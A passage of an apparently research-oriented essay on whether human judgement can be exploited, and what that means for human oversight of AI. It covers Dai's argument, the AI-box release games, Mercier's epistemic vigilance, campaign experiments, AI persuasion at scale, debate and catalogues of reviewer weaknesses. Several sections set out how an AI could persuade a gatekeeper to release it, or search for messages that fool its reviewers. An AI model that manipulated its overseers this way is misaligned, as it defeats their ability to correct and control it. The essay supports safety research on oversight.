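The argument depends mostly on step 3, for which Dai offered no experiment. He wrote that he saw "no reason not to expect" that human values have similar problems, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that people are safe.

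To show how intuition might fail in unfamiliar conditions, he imagined someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if they save it first but never plan to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy elsewhere. Nothing in human history has trained anyone's instincts on such questions. Always refusing to shut the game down could also be a mistake, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

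Step 6 can hold even when nobody intends any harm. Suppose a powerful AI system asks its human supervisor to approve a plan. If some questions can distort her judgement, the system has to break the plan into smaller questions that she can handle, and work out from her answers what she would have said about the whole plan. If it did this badly, it could mislead her by accident.

### Rare bugs or a small safe region

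In the modest version of the argument, people have the equivalent of software bugs, which make them behave badly in a few unusual cases. Dai said he held this view until the comparison with machine learning changed his mind. He then came to the strong version, that "humans probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" and behave badly outside it.

The strong version sounds extravagant, but image classifiers, programs that label pictures, do behave like this. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how someone can make some pixels very slightly darker and others very slightly lighter, so that a person notices nothing but the classifier gives a nonsensical label with complete confidence. A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose a picture consists of n numbers, and changing any one of them by a tiny amount ε moves the score for the wrong label up or down by w ×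 ε. An attacker who chooses the right direction for every number raises the score by

n × w × ε

whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about

√n × w × ε

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the chosen changes have nearly 400 times the effect of random ones. Real classifiers are more complicated, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they resemble this simple case closely enough for it to explain much of their weakness.

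Failures can therefore lie very close to almost every ordinary picture and still hardly ever turn up by accident. If human judgement were similar, centuries of ordinary conversation might never have revealed its failures, and the fact that people cope well in daily life would be poor evidence against the strong version.

Language probably does not give a persuader anything like 150,000 small adjustments. A paragraph has perhaps a hundred words, the reader sees each of them, and changing one usually changes the meaning. Pictures, sound and video allow far more small adjustments. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported that altered images which fool classifiers also influence people, and he worried about video, audio and text generated live for a particular viewer.

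The modest version could be dangerous too if someone searches hard enough. If a fraction p of possible messages would make a reviewer accept a wrong answer, the chance of finding at least one in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a one in 10,000 chance of working, a person who tries 100 messages has about a 1% chance of success, while a machine that tries 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* likewise warns against using an automated check that is nearly always right on natural inputs to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones. This calculation assumes that the searcher can tell which messages worked and that failed attempts don't make the reviewer more suspicious. Both assumptions are more likely to hold when the target is software than when it is a person.

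### How well people have searched

People have searched for ways to persuade and deceive each other slowly and with poor feedback. A con artist meets a limited number of victims and rarely learns which part of the story convinced them. An advertiser may change the slogan, the picture and the price together, then wait weeks for sales figures that also depend on the weather and the competition. Cialdini drew his six principles largely from salespeople and fundraisers, so his list mostly contains techniques they had already found. Even the American nudge units ran only 126 trials, though these had millions of participants. The list of known vulnerabilities may therefore reflect how limited the search has been more than how many vulnerabilities people have.

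Proponents often compare undiscovered human weaknesses to zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so cannot fix. On this view, any mind that evolved without a designer would be a patchwork with such flaws, and no one could start to map them until sensors and computers recorded the behaviour of thousands or millions of people. Social media companies now have such records. They can show different versions of a feed to different users, keep whichever changes behaviour most, and repeat the process automatically.

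The comparison with software is misleading in some respects. An attack that works on one copy of a program works on every copy, because they all have the same flaw. People differ from one another, and even one person's response to an anchoring question hardly predicts their response to the next. A software flaw can also give an attacker complete control of a machine, whereas most measured effects on people are shifts in a group's average response.

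*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that the chance of finding an exploit also depends on the attacker's computing power and knowledge of the target. An attacker might know only roughly how the target works, be able to send it inputs and see the responses, or have its full code and internal settings. With people, a persuader can usually try arguments and see the responses, but this is slow. Someone who has rejected an argument also remembers it, so the persuader can't start over with her as if it were new.

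*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on attacks and defences, describes gradient descent as basically the only way to generate adversarial examples. This method calculates how each small change to the input would affect the output, then makes the most useful changes. Nobody can do that calculation on a brain, but a model that accurately predicted people's responses might serve as a substitute. An attacker could use the model to search in private for inputs that work, and show people only the results.

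Vulnerabilities in people, however, are probably harder to fix than the comparison with computer systems suggests. A software company can send the same fix to every customer. Even machine-learning systems, which developers can retrain on the attacks that worked, remain vulnerable after hundreds or thousands of papers on defences.

### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, tried to demonstrate a human vulnerability directly. Some people had proposed keeping a powerful AI system in sealed hardware (a "box"), with text as its only channel to the outside. Yudkowsky replied that the system would talk someone into releasing it. When people said nothing could persuade them to release it, he offered to play the AI in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, with them as the "gatekeeper". He would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper held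 out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 that July. He won both games, according to *AI-Box Experiment*, a short account of them. Afterwards he wrote rules for repeating the test. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must knowingly decide to release the AI, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but he can resist however he likes, even by illogically refusing to be convinced. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

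Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought readers of a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that argument. Many readers disbelieved the result. In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible*, he quotes one who thought he could win by typing "No" every few minutes while reading other websites, and another who suspected the tests were faked. He also reports playing three later games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

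In games played by other people, the AI player has sometimes won and sometimes lost. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two wins and proposed changes to the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by someone who gave in. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

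Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the players had been a random sample, which they weren't, three wins in five games would be compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The stakes for the gatekeepers were also tiny compared with those of releasing a dangerous machine.

The missing transcripts are a more serious problem, because without them nobody can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have been manipulated, heard a good argument within the story, or even decided that losing would be a useful public warning about AI. Only manipulation would clearly point to a vulnerability, and even then it might be a familiar one, such as guilt or the wish to seem consistent. The games are still evidence against the claim that no one could persuade a determined gatekeeper. Those who find the games worrying add that a human played the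 AI, so a more capable persuader should do better.

The rules also remove some ordinary protections. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The gatekeeper plays alone and may not consult friends. A commenter on the losing AI player's account wrote that, faced with a real boxed AI, he would sleep on its argument and ask other smart people about it.

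### The replies to Dai

The most detailed reply to Dai came from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. (By December 2025, he headed work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind.) Shah expected people's quick moral intuitions to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments. He was less sure that explicit reasoning would, because people can often tell when they don't know something, which should help them notice a suspicious input. Psychologists call a related wariness towards what other people say epistemic vigilance.

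Shah also pointed out that image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from, while human reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones in which people evolved. This is the best objection to the strong version of the view, since reasoning that can handle calculus and spaceflight doesn't seem to work only in a narrow range of situations. But scientists had time and colleagues, and in studying nature they faced no opponent trying to mislead them. Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach the right answers after enough discussion with friendly people, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. Shah agreed, on balance, that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. Their remaining disagreement mattered most for quick judgements under pressure, which are common in oversight.

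Another participant, Vladimir Slepnev, trusted instinct more than reflection. He wrote that a grand theory might lead someone to think they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and that a gut feeling would stop them. Dai first objected that gut feelings come from a narrow set of experiences, but later suggested that intuition and reasoning act as checks on each other, because a person feels confused when the two conflict and can stop to think.

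Dai doubted that the checks that intuition and reasoning place on each other would survive a determined search. Both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thought the checks often work against human manipulators, although he suggested that cults and Nazism show them failing. Suppose intuition misses one bad argument in ten and reasoning also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad argument in a hundred gets past both, but if they fail on the same arguments, one in ten does. A searcher who can see which arguments get through will keep those, so a lower rate makes the search longer but does not necessarily stop it.

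Machine learning research partly tests this idea. Shah told Dai that inputs designed to fool one neural network often fool others with a different design, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Less similar methods, such as comparing a new picture with the closest known examples, tend to be harder to fool. A person's protection would depend on how differently intuition and reasoning fail, and neither man had evidence about that.

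Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, accepted that people behave badly on some inputs but asked what else the comparison contributed. He thought the human problem and its available solutions differed considerably in their details from those in machine-learning security. He suggested studying which pressures corrupt people's values, building AI that helps people work out what they want, and changing institutions. Few of these ideas come from work on image classifiers. Dai answered that the comparison should change how much people distrust human judgement and how hard they expect the problem to be. That is a reasonable use of an analogy, but it depends on step 3 being true to the degree the strong version requires.

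Another commenter asked how values could be vulnerable at all. A classifier that labels a cat as guacamole is wrong because the picture shows a cat, but there may be no comparable fact that makes a person's values wrong. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought that people's judgements become close to random in unfamiliar cases, and that it would be odd to treat random answers as what someone really values. The objection matters less for much of oversight, where a reviewer judges facts, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw.

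### What an experiment would have to find

Because such facts have right answers, researchers could test the argument on them. They would search for messages that make people accept false claims, then try the most successful ones on new people. They would also need to run the same search for true claims. If people accepted true claims far more readily than false ones, however long the search went on, their judgement would be tracking the evidence reasonably well.

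A message found by a machine might persuade people simply because it is confident, long or repetitive, which are known techniques, so its success would not be enough to show an undiscovered vulnerability. Researchers would also have to compare the machine's most effective messages with the best messages built on known techniques, and check whether the machine's messages still worked on people who had time, sources and someone to consult. Existing experiments in which machines searched for human weaknesses have done only part of this, and many used simple laboratory tasks.

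The modest and strong versions also imply different results from longer searches. If people have only a few rare bugs, searches from different starting points should keep finding the same ones, and extra effort should turn up fewer and fewer new ones. If bad behaviour surrounds a small safe region, new searches should keep finding new failures close to ordinary messages. A search that found nothing would be harder to interpret, because the search method may only have been too weak. Several defences in machine learning looked sound until someone attacked them with a better method.

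## The views that people resist persuasion, or that known techniques are enough

Wei Dai's worry about undiscovered human weaknesses would matter less if either of two other views were right. The resistance view is that people are hard to fool, so even a long search would find little that works on them. The familiar-techniques view is that ordinary persuasion becomes dangerous once a machine can do it cheaply, tirelessly and with millions of people at once, so the machine wouldn't need exotic tricks.

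### Why listeners have to be careful

The view that people resist persuasion starts from the evolutionary question of why people still listen to each other. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to affect their listeners, which a falsehood may do as well as the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening did more harm than good. Since people talk all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. They call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance.

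A simplified calculation shows what vigilance has to achieve. Suppose a share h of messages is honest, and that believing an honest message gains the listener b while believing a dishonest one costs c. If the listener accepts a share t of the honest messages and a share f of the dishonest ones, the average message is worth

h × t × b − (1 − h) × f × c

Suppose 70% of messages are honest, believing an honest message brings a benefit of b, and believing a lie does 4b of harm. Someone who believes everything loses 0.5b per message on average. Someone who believes 80% of the honest messages and 20% of the lies gains 0.32b. When lies are very harmful, people can be better off rejecting many true messages to avoid believing a few false ones.

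Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also, mostly without noticing, keep track of where everyone is going.

Some psychologists think that people believe first and check later. Their best-known evidence comes from Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson and colleagues (2005) used statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. Levine's truth-default theory also has a problem,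 because someone who wasn't already monitoring the speaker would have trouble noticing anything suspicious.

### Mercier's case that people are too stubborn

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, developed this into a general argument against the idea that people are gullible. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviewed experiments and concluded that people check messages against their existing beliefs and consider whether the source is competent and well-meaning. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) adds historical cases, such as medieval priests who despaired of peasants ignoring their teaching. He also argues there that Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that interviewed him about the book, reports his view that people are "much too hard rather than too easy to influence".

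Mercier thinks people started out ignoring most of what others said and became more open as they gained ways to check it, rather than starting out gullible and slowly becoming more suspicious in an arms race with liars. His view implies that someone who loses the ability to check should become more stubborn, not more gullible.

Mercier still has to explain why absurd beliefs spread. Some, such as the belief that the earth is flat, seem intuitive to people who have no other information. People profess others without acting on them, perhaps to impress or annoy someone. Mercier thinks people more often err by rejecting something true than by accepting something false, as when they reject the evidence that vaccines work.

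That claim seems to conflict with the lie-detection experiments, in which judges believed just over half of the lies. The judges may have believed them because they had no prior opinion about a stranger's story and lost nothing by accepting it. People may reject too much when a message contradicts their beliefs and accept too much when they have no view and nothing at stake, and reviewers can be in either position.

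A commenter on *I'm interviewing the author of Not Born Yesterday*, a forum thread about the 80,000 Hours interview, pointed out that the evolutionary argument only gives a reason to think people avoid beliefs that harm them, and a false belief may do its holder no harm. In the calculation above, c is zero for a listener who loses nothing by believing lies, so that listener has no reason to check. A paid reviewer who approves a faulty program may be in this position, because other people suffer the consequences. Mercier's argument is therefore more reassuring about reviewers who have to answer for their mistakes.

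### What election campaigns achieve

Elections provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory, because real campaigns choose their own targets and messages and want to win. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. Most of these studies randomly assigned which American voters received a campaign's letters, calls, visits or advertisements. The new studies followed canvassers from Working America, an organisation that talks to voters on their doorsteps.

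| What the campaign did | Average effect on support (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact in the last two months of a general election (earlier studies) | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Personal contact in the last two months (earlier and new studies) | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| Earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| Earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
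| Contact before a vote on a ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Contact before a party primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact late in a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the result, because voters were chosen at random for contact. Poor canvassing doesn't explain it either, since the canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

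The difference between these elections fits Mercier's account. Close to a general election, voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have already heard most of the arguments, so they have plenty to check a message against. A primary or a ballot measure gives them no party label to use. In this respect, a reviewer of unfamiliar code is more like someone voting on an obscure ballot measure than someone choosing a president.

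The election results are weaker evidence that people resist persuasion wisely. They show that voters rarely changed their minds, but not whether the voters were right to keep their views. Someone who ignores every argument can't be fooled, but she would make a poor reviewer because she can't be informed either.

Advertising raises a similar difficulty, since companies probably wouldn't keep paying for it if it didn't work. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* quotes Mercier's answer that many products are practically identical. A shopper loses nothing by letting a pleasant advertisement decide between two toothpastes, though the choice matters a lot to the companies. The reviewer agrees that this isn't gullibility but thinks it still gives manipulators an opportunity. Raters who compare two AI answers that look equally good are in a similar position to the shopper,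 except that one answer may be wrong.

### Speakers without a reputation

Vigilance evolved among human speakers, who give listeners some basis for trusting or doubting them. A doctor who confidently recommends a drug risks her reputation, and a patient can ask whether the manufacturer pays her. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts Mercier's argument about human speakers but denies that it extends to AI. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, which tend to be fluent and confident. The models therefore sound like trustworthy experts without taking the risks that make an expert's confidence informative.

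In a plain chat, the reader may also have no source to check. When a model does supply references, the invented ones look just like the real ones. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model wrote without grounding them in the literature. The check found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

Readers may imagine a speaker behind AI text. Kubsch suggests that someone who thinks of science as technical and certain will assume that any answer that sounds this way comes from an expert. People who distrust other people may also turn to AI because it seems neutral, a pattern that *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) calls deferred trust. But a model that seems neutral may still serve its developer's interests, or have learned to pursue a goal its users wouldn't want. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*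 (2026) proposes that AI text may not prompt people to evaluate its source at all, while its imitation of scientific writing helps it pass their checks on content.

People's vigilance toward other people has gaps too. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes research suggesting that people weigh advice much as an ideal reasoner would, given what they know about the adviser. It also cites a finding that listeners are not on guard against speakers who exploit how they interpret what is said. Someone who chose a true statement in order to mislead would be exploiting this kind of gap.

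The best reply to Kubsch is that people can still judge what a message says, whoever or whatever produced it. Kubsch accepts this and cites experiments in which people read more slowly when a claim contradicted what they knew, even when their task was to ignore the contradiction. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which talking with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. The arguments seem to have mattered more than the speaker, which supports the reply but also suggests that telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them much.

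Readers can check content only as far as their knowledge allows. In Kubsch's example, a student asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A student who knows that energy is conserved can easily reject the answer that each bounce "uses up" energy. Another answer cites the work-energy theorem and attributes the loss to gravity. This is also wrong, because the ball regains on the way down the energy it lost to gravity on the way up. The energy goes into heat and sound when the ball hits the floor. A student who can't work this out may still sense that the explanation doesn't quite fit, and the sensible response is to leave the question open and ask someone. Whether she does so or accepts the answer because of its impressive terminology depends on her habits as well as her knowledge.

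Reputation could also return in another form, since users will stop trusting a chatbot if they keep discovering its mistakes. But they can discover mistakes only on questions they can check, and some of the most worrying versions of the familiar-techniques view depend on this limit.

### Ordinary persuasion at scale

Beth Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* is an early and detailed statement of the view that known techniques are enough. Barnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of the view that people resist persuasion. She expects evolution to have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation, and she doubts that social media has been as influential as people fear. But she argues that persuasion is limited by how much time people can spend on each other. A canvasser gets a few minutes with a voter, while a spouse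 may get decades and probably has far more influence. A company with a good enough chatbot could give every voter a charming, attentive companion, which no political party could do.

The techniques themselves could be ordinary. Barnes guesses that much of persuading people comes down to "fairly standard tactics", rhetorical flourish, and faking empathy and membership of the right group. She described three systems and estimated the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of dedicated effort:

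- A persuader that talks to people who know it may be lying, and still has an even chance of becoming their most trusted source for the next few days (15%).
- A companion that, after some months, has an even chance of influencing someone's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would (30%).
- An assistant that is so reliable on everyday matters that people have an even chance of turning to it on questions they can't check, and letting it filter their news (30%).

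Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", and they work better as a ranking than as measurements. The assistant is the most relevant to oversight, because it could mislead someone whose vigilance was working properly. The user tests the assistant on questions she understands, finds it nearly always right, and reasonably concludes that it is competent. But she wrongly assumes that it behaves the same way on questions she can't check. A reviewer who has found an agent's last 500 changes sound might make the same mistake with the next one.

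Campaign effects have been found to fade, but Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need to convince someone permanently if the person trusts it above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off.

An AI system could also improve ordinary messages by testing them on far more people than any campaign can reach. To compare two versions of a message, a persuader needs roughly

n = 16 × s² / d²

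people for each version, where s is the standard deviation of their answers and d is the difference the persuader wants to be able to detect. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size by the usual statistical test.) If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a one-point difference takes 10,000 people per version. Few teams of canvassers could afford many such tests. A chatbot with two million users could try 200 versions, then retest the best few to rule out luck. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice chats, at $20 an hour.

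Even human campaigns have gained from testing. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017), Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners, reports that Working America used early experiments to find groups of voters who were easier to persuade. In one state, targeting these groups brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing targets from polls and intuition. Kalla and Broockman warn in their main paper that such exceptions could be flukes. The gain, if real, required no new persuasive technique.

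Current persuasion research gives some support to the view that known techniques are enough. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the shortage of human workers that has limited scams and personalised influence campaigns. They attribute their models' advantage over expert humans largely to how much information the models supplied and how fast, because a model limited to human speed and message length only tied with coached debaters.

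*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further. It argues that trusting a very capable AI will mostly be in people's interest, so the question is whether they notice when something it tells them is off and care enough to pursue it. On this view, the usual image of a salesman wearing down a customer is wrong. One commenter on the paper doubted that this would matter much unless the AI were superhuman at persuading or deciding. He wrote that human technical advisers are often biased too, and that they have real influence over politicians without being extremely persuasive. The comparison is fair for an AI that is one adviser among several. It is less reassuring if everyone consults the same model, because there may then be no second adviser with different biases to point out the mistake.

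Barnes herself thought the threat might be about a tenth as large as that from the more standard scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. She noted that previous fears about new media corrupting public judgement had mostly proved wrong, and that what people say just after a conversation poorly predicts what they will believe or do later. Competition may also limit persuasion, as when voters hear from both sides near an election, but a reviewer who reads the output of a single AI system may hear only one side.

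### What each view predicts

The two views, and the view that people have many hidden vulnerabilities, lead to different expectations.

| | People resist persuasion | Familiar techniques are enough | Hidden vulnerabilities are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion experiments | True claims persuade far better than false ones, and firm opinions barely move | Effects grow with the amount of information, contact and trust | A machine's best messages beat the best use of known techniques, even at human speed and length |
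| Reviewers | Reviewers who know the subject and answer for mistakes rarely approve wrong outputs | False approvals rise with fluent writing, heavy workloads and a system's good record | False approvals stay common even among experts with time and sources |
| Defences | Better knowledge, access to sources and a personal stake should be enough | Shorter messages, limited contact and independent spot checks should help a lot | Decisions must depend less on any one person's judgement |

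Experiments that compare true claims with false ones should use claims that are equally surprising. Otherwise people might accept the true ones just because they sound more familiar.

Testing reviewers under time pressure would better distinguish the view that people resist persuasion from the view that known techniques are enough. If Mercier is right that people tend to reject what they can't check, hurried reviewers should reject more outputs, including good ones. They should instead approve more wrong outputs if people rely on fluency and confidence when they have no time to think.

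The tie between coached debaters and the slowed-down model is some evidence against hidden vulnerabilities, at least in short political chats. But Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the model to persuade by providing information, so the experiment didn't search for unusual techniques and could easily have missed them.

Testing the effect of trust built up over months requires a different experiment. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to work with an accurate system for either a day or several weeks, then have the system make the same subtle mistake for everyone. If the reviewers who used it for several weeks miss the mistake more often, Barnes's worry about assistants applies to oversight too.

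## The case for cataloguing vulnerabilities in advance

Enough experiments on reviewers would produce a catalogue of the conditions under which people approve wrong outputs. The best-known argument for starting such experiments before AI systems can exploit those conditions is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI. They argued that only testing people could show whether they were good enough judges to oversee advanced AI, though they didn't propose a catalogue as such.

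### Debate as an amplifier

Training on people's answers works badly for hard questions, because people are biased, lack knowledge or run out of time. Debate might get better answers from the same people, because a judge can often follow an argument she couldn't have thought of, or check a fact she wouldn't have known to look for.

On this account, however, the debaters learn to say whatever wins, and what wins depends on the judge. If she changes her mind when a debater points out her bias, misleading her becomes a losing strategy, and her verdicts after a debate are better than her unaided judgement. If she instead accepts whatever fits her prejudices, debate makes her verdicts worse.

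Irving and Askell suspected that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability and fails when they are below it, but they called this "only intuition". The range between failure and success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which they mention when discussing teams of judges, describes a simpler procedure that does have a threshold. If n judges (an odd number) vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

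P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With 25 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. Debate isn't a vote, so the theorem doesn't show that debate has a threshold too. It also assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes. If one trick fools all 25, the panel is no better than a single judge, so anyone assembling a panel needs to know which weaknesses its members share.

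Since language models in 2019 couldn't argue well enough to test judges, Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. The experimenters would choose questions whose answers they knew but the judge didn't, with a plausible wrong answer for one side to defend. The judge would need some facts they could check. The debaters would have to avoid giveaways that an AI system wouldn't show, such as hesitating while making up a lie.

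Their own informal trials showed how easily such a test can go wrong. In one game, two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each side. The honest player usually won. But a judge could have won the game for the honest side by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. In a debate on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been in the room chose the liar, because the honest debater never noticed that the question had been misunderstood. In a second debate, on a different topic, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges chose correctly.

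Judges who can't ask questions may misunderstand what a debate is about, and letting them ask may help. Two debates are weak evidence for this, but they illustrate the kind of result a catalogue could include. Irving and Askell worried most that experiments would make a method look safe when it wasn't. Most people have little practice at sustained, consistent lying, so an honest debater may win only because the opponent lies badly. They therefore wanted experimenters to ask whether honesty was the winning strategy for skilled debaters, not just whether the honest side had won.

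### Human error as a design problem

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose research agenda on human supervision takes many of its questions from the 2019 paper. The institute treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which imperfect or self-interested people still produce a good result together. It assumes that an AI model knows more about a task than its human raters, that someone could in principle establish how good the model's outputs really are, and that the raters may have help from weaker AI systems. The problem is then to find a procedure that rewards good outputs even though the raters make mistakes.

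One possibility is to give more weight to confident raters. If raters make unrelated mistakes on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

so a rater who is right 90% of the time should count more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. This works only if confidence goes with accuracy. If a fluent wrong answer makes a rater both mistaken and sure of herself, the weighting makes her mistake count for more. A designer would have to know which features of an output have that effect.

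The institute's agenda also covers how reflection time and discussion affect raters' judgments. Raters who reflect for longer may judge better, but they produce fewer ratings to train on. Raters who confer before rating may correct one another's errors or copy them. The institute also wants to know what raters should ask the model, and when they rely on an AI assistant too much or too little.

The agenda also gives a reason not to treat every superficial cue as a weakness. Non-experts can judge how far to trust a human expert partly from a message's tone, confidence or crispness, and the institute asks whether AI models give similar signals. Such a cue may be informative until training rewards models for producing it, so a catalogue entry would have to specify when the cue misleads people.

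### Four uses for a catalogue

Developers could use a catalogue to choose and train reviewers. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", encouraged by Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. That research found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. It also found that brief training in probability improved forecasts for a year or more. The evidence on anchoring and lie detection is less encouraging, since people's scores on those tests differ by little more than chance would produce. An organisation would therefore want to know whether some people reliably resist a given vulnerability before building a recruitment test around it.

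It may be easier to change what reviewers see. Deceptive Design describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, asked 200 students to choose a magazine subscription. When the options were web-only for $59 and print-and-web for $125, 32% chose print-and-web. When he added a print-only subscription for $125, nobody chose it, but the share choosing print-and-web rose to 84%. Later experiments found that such decoys work mainly when people compare options described in numbers, and often fail when people can see or try the products. An AI agent could produce the same effect, intentionally or not, by offering a reviewer three plans, one of them a worse copy of another. A developer could prevent this by having the reviewer score each plan separately against fixed criteria.

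Finding a weakness can also lead researchers to change the format of a debate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that debaters could win by using ambiguous language, and proposed a form of cross-examination to establish what a debater had meant. The UK AI Security Institute wants researchers to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, because more recent human debate experiments left it out.

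A catalogue would also help people build tests and detectors. A tester could add a known cue to both right and wrong outputs and see whether reviewers approve more of them. A program could flag outputs that contain the cue, or rewrite them in a plain style before a person reads them. The institute already suggests paraphrasing tools, though to keep confidential material from human auditors.

Finally, a developer or a government could forbid models to use a listed technique. Such a rule needs a description of the technique precise enough for two people to agree on whether a model broke the rule in a given conversation.

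### A sample entry

The tendency to mistake longer arguments for stronger ones is a fairly harmless example. The entry below draws on Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiment and the finding about longer AI explanations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An output contains extra text or extra arguments that add no evidence, and the reviewer has little time or reason to read closely |
| Evidence | Students with nothing at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak; users trusted longer AI explanations more |
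| Size | The experiments establish a direction, but not a false-approval rate for professional reviewers |
| Who is affected | People with little at stake; students who might have to sit the exam found nine weak arguments less convincing than three |
| Warning sign | Approvals rise with word count among equally accurate outputs, or reviewers praise the number of reasons and can't name the one that matters |
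| Countermeasure | Limit length, or ask for the single reason on which the answer depends and check that one |

An organisation would most need to fill in the row on size for its own reviewers. Suppose it collects 400 wrong answers and pads half of them with text that adds nothing. If reviewers approve 40 of the 200 short answers and 60 of the 200 padded ones, padding raises the false-approval rate from 20% to 30%. Even with 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval for that ten-point rise runs from about 2 to 18 points. The organisation should pad some right answers as well. If approvals of those rise just as much, reviewers are responding to length regardless of whether the answer is true. The organisation should also test any length limit it uses as a countermeasure, because a strict limit could cut out evidence that reviewers need.

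### Existing catalogues

Harry Brignull, a designer who coined the term "dark patterns", has run a website on deceptive interfaces since 2010. It lists things designers do, such as faking scarcity, hiding costs until the last step, or wording an option to decline so that users feel ashamed to choose it. The site, Deceptive Design, describes a tool called AppBooster that asked people to rate an app thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It invited satisfied users to post a public review and sent dissatisfied ones to a private support thread, without telling either group why. Apple and Google now forbid this in their app stores. They can enforce the rule without proving what anyone was thinking, because the pattern is visible on the screen.

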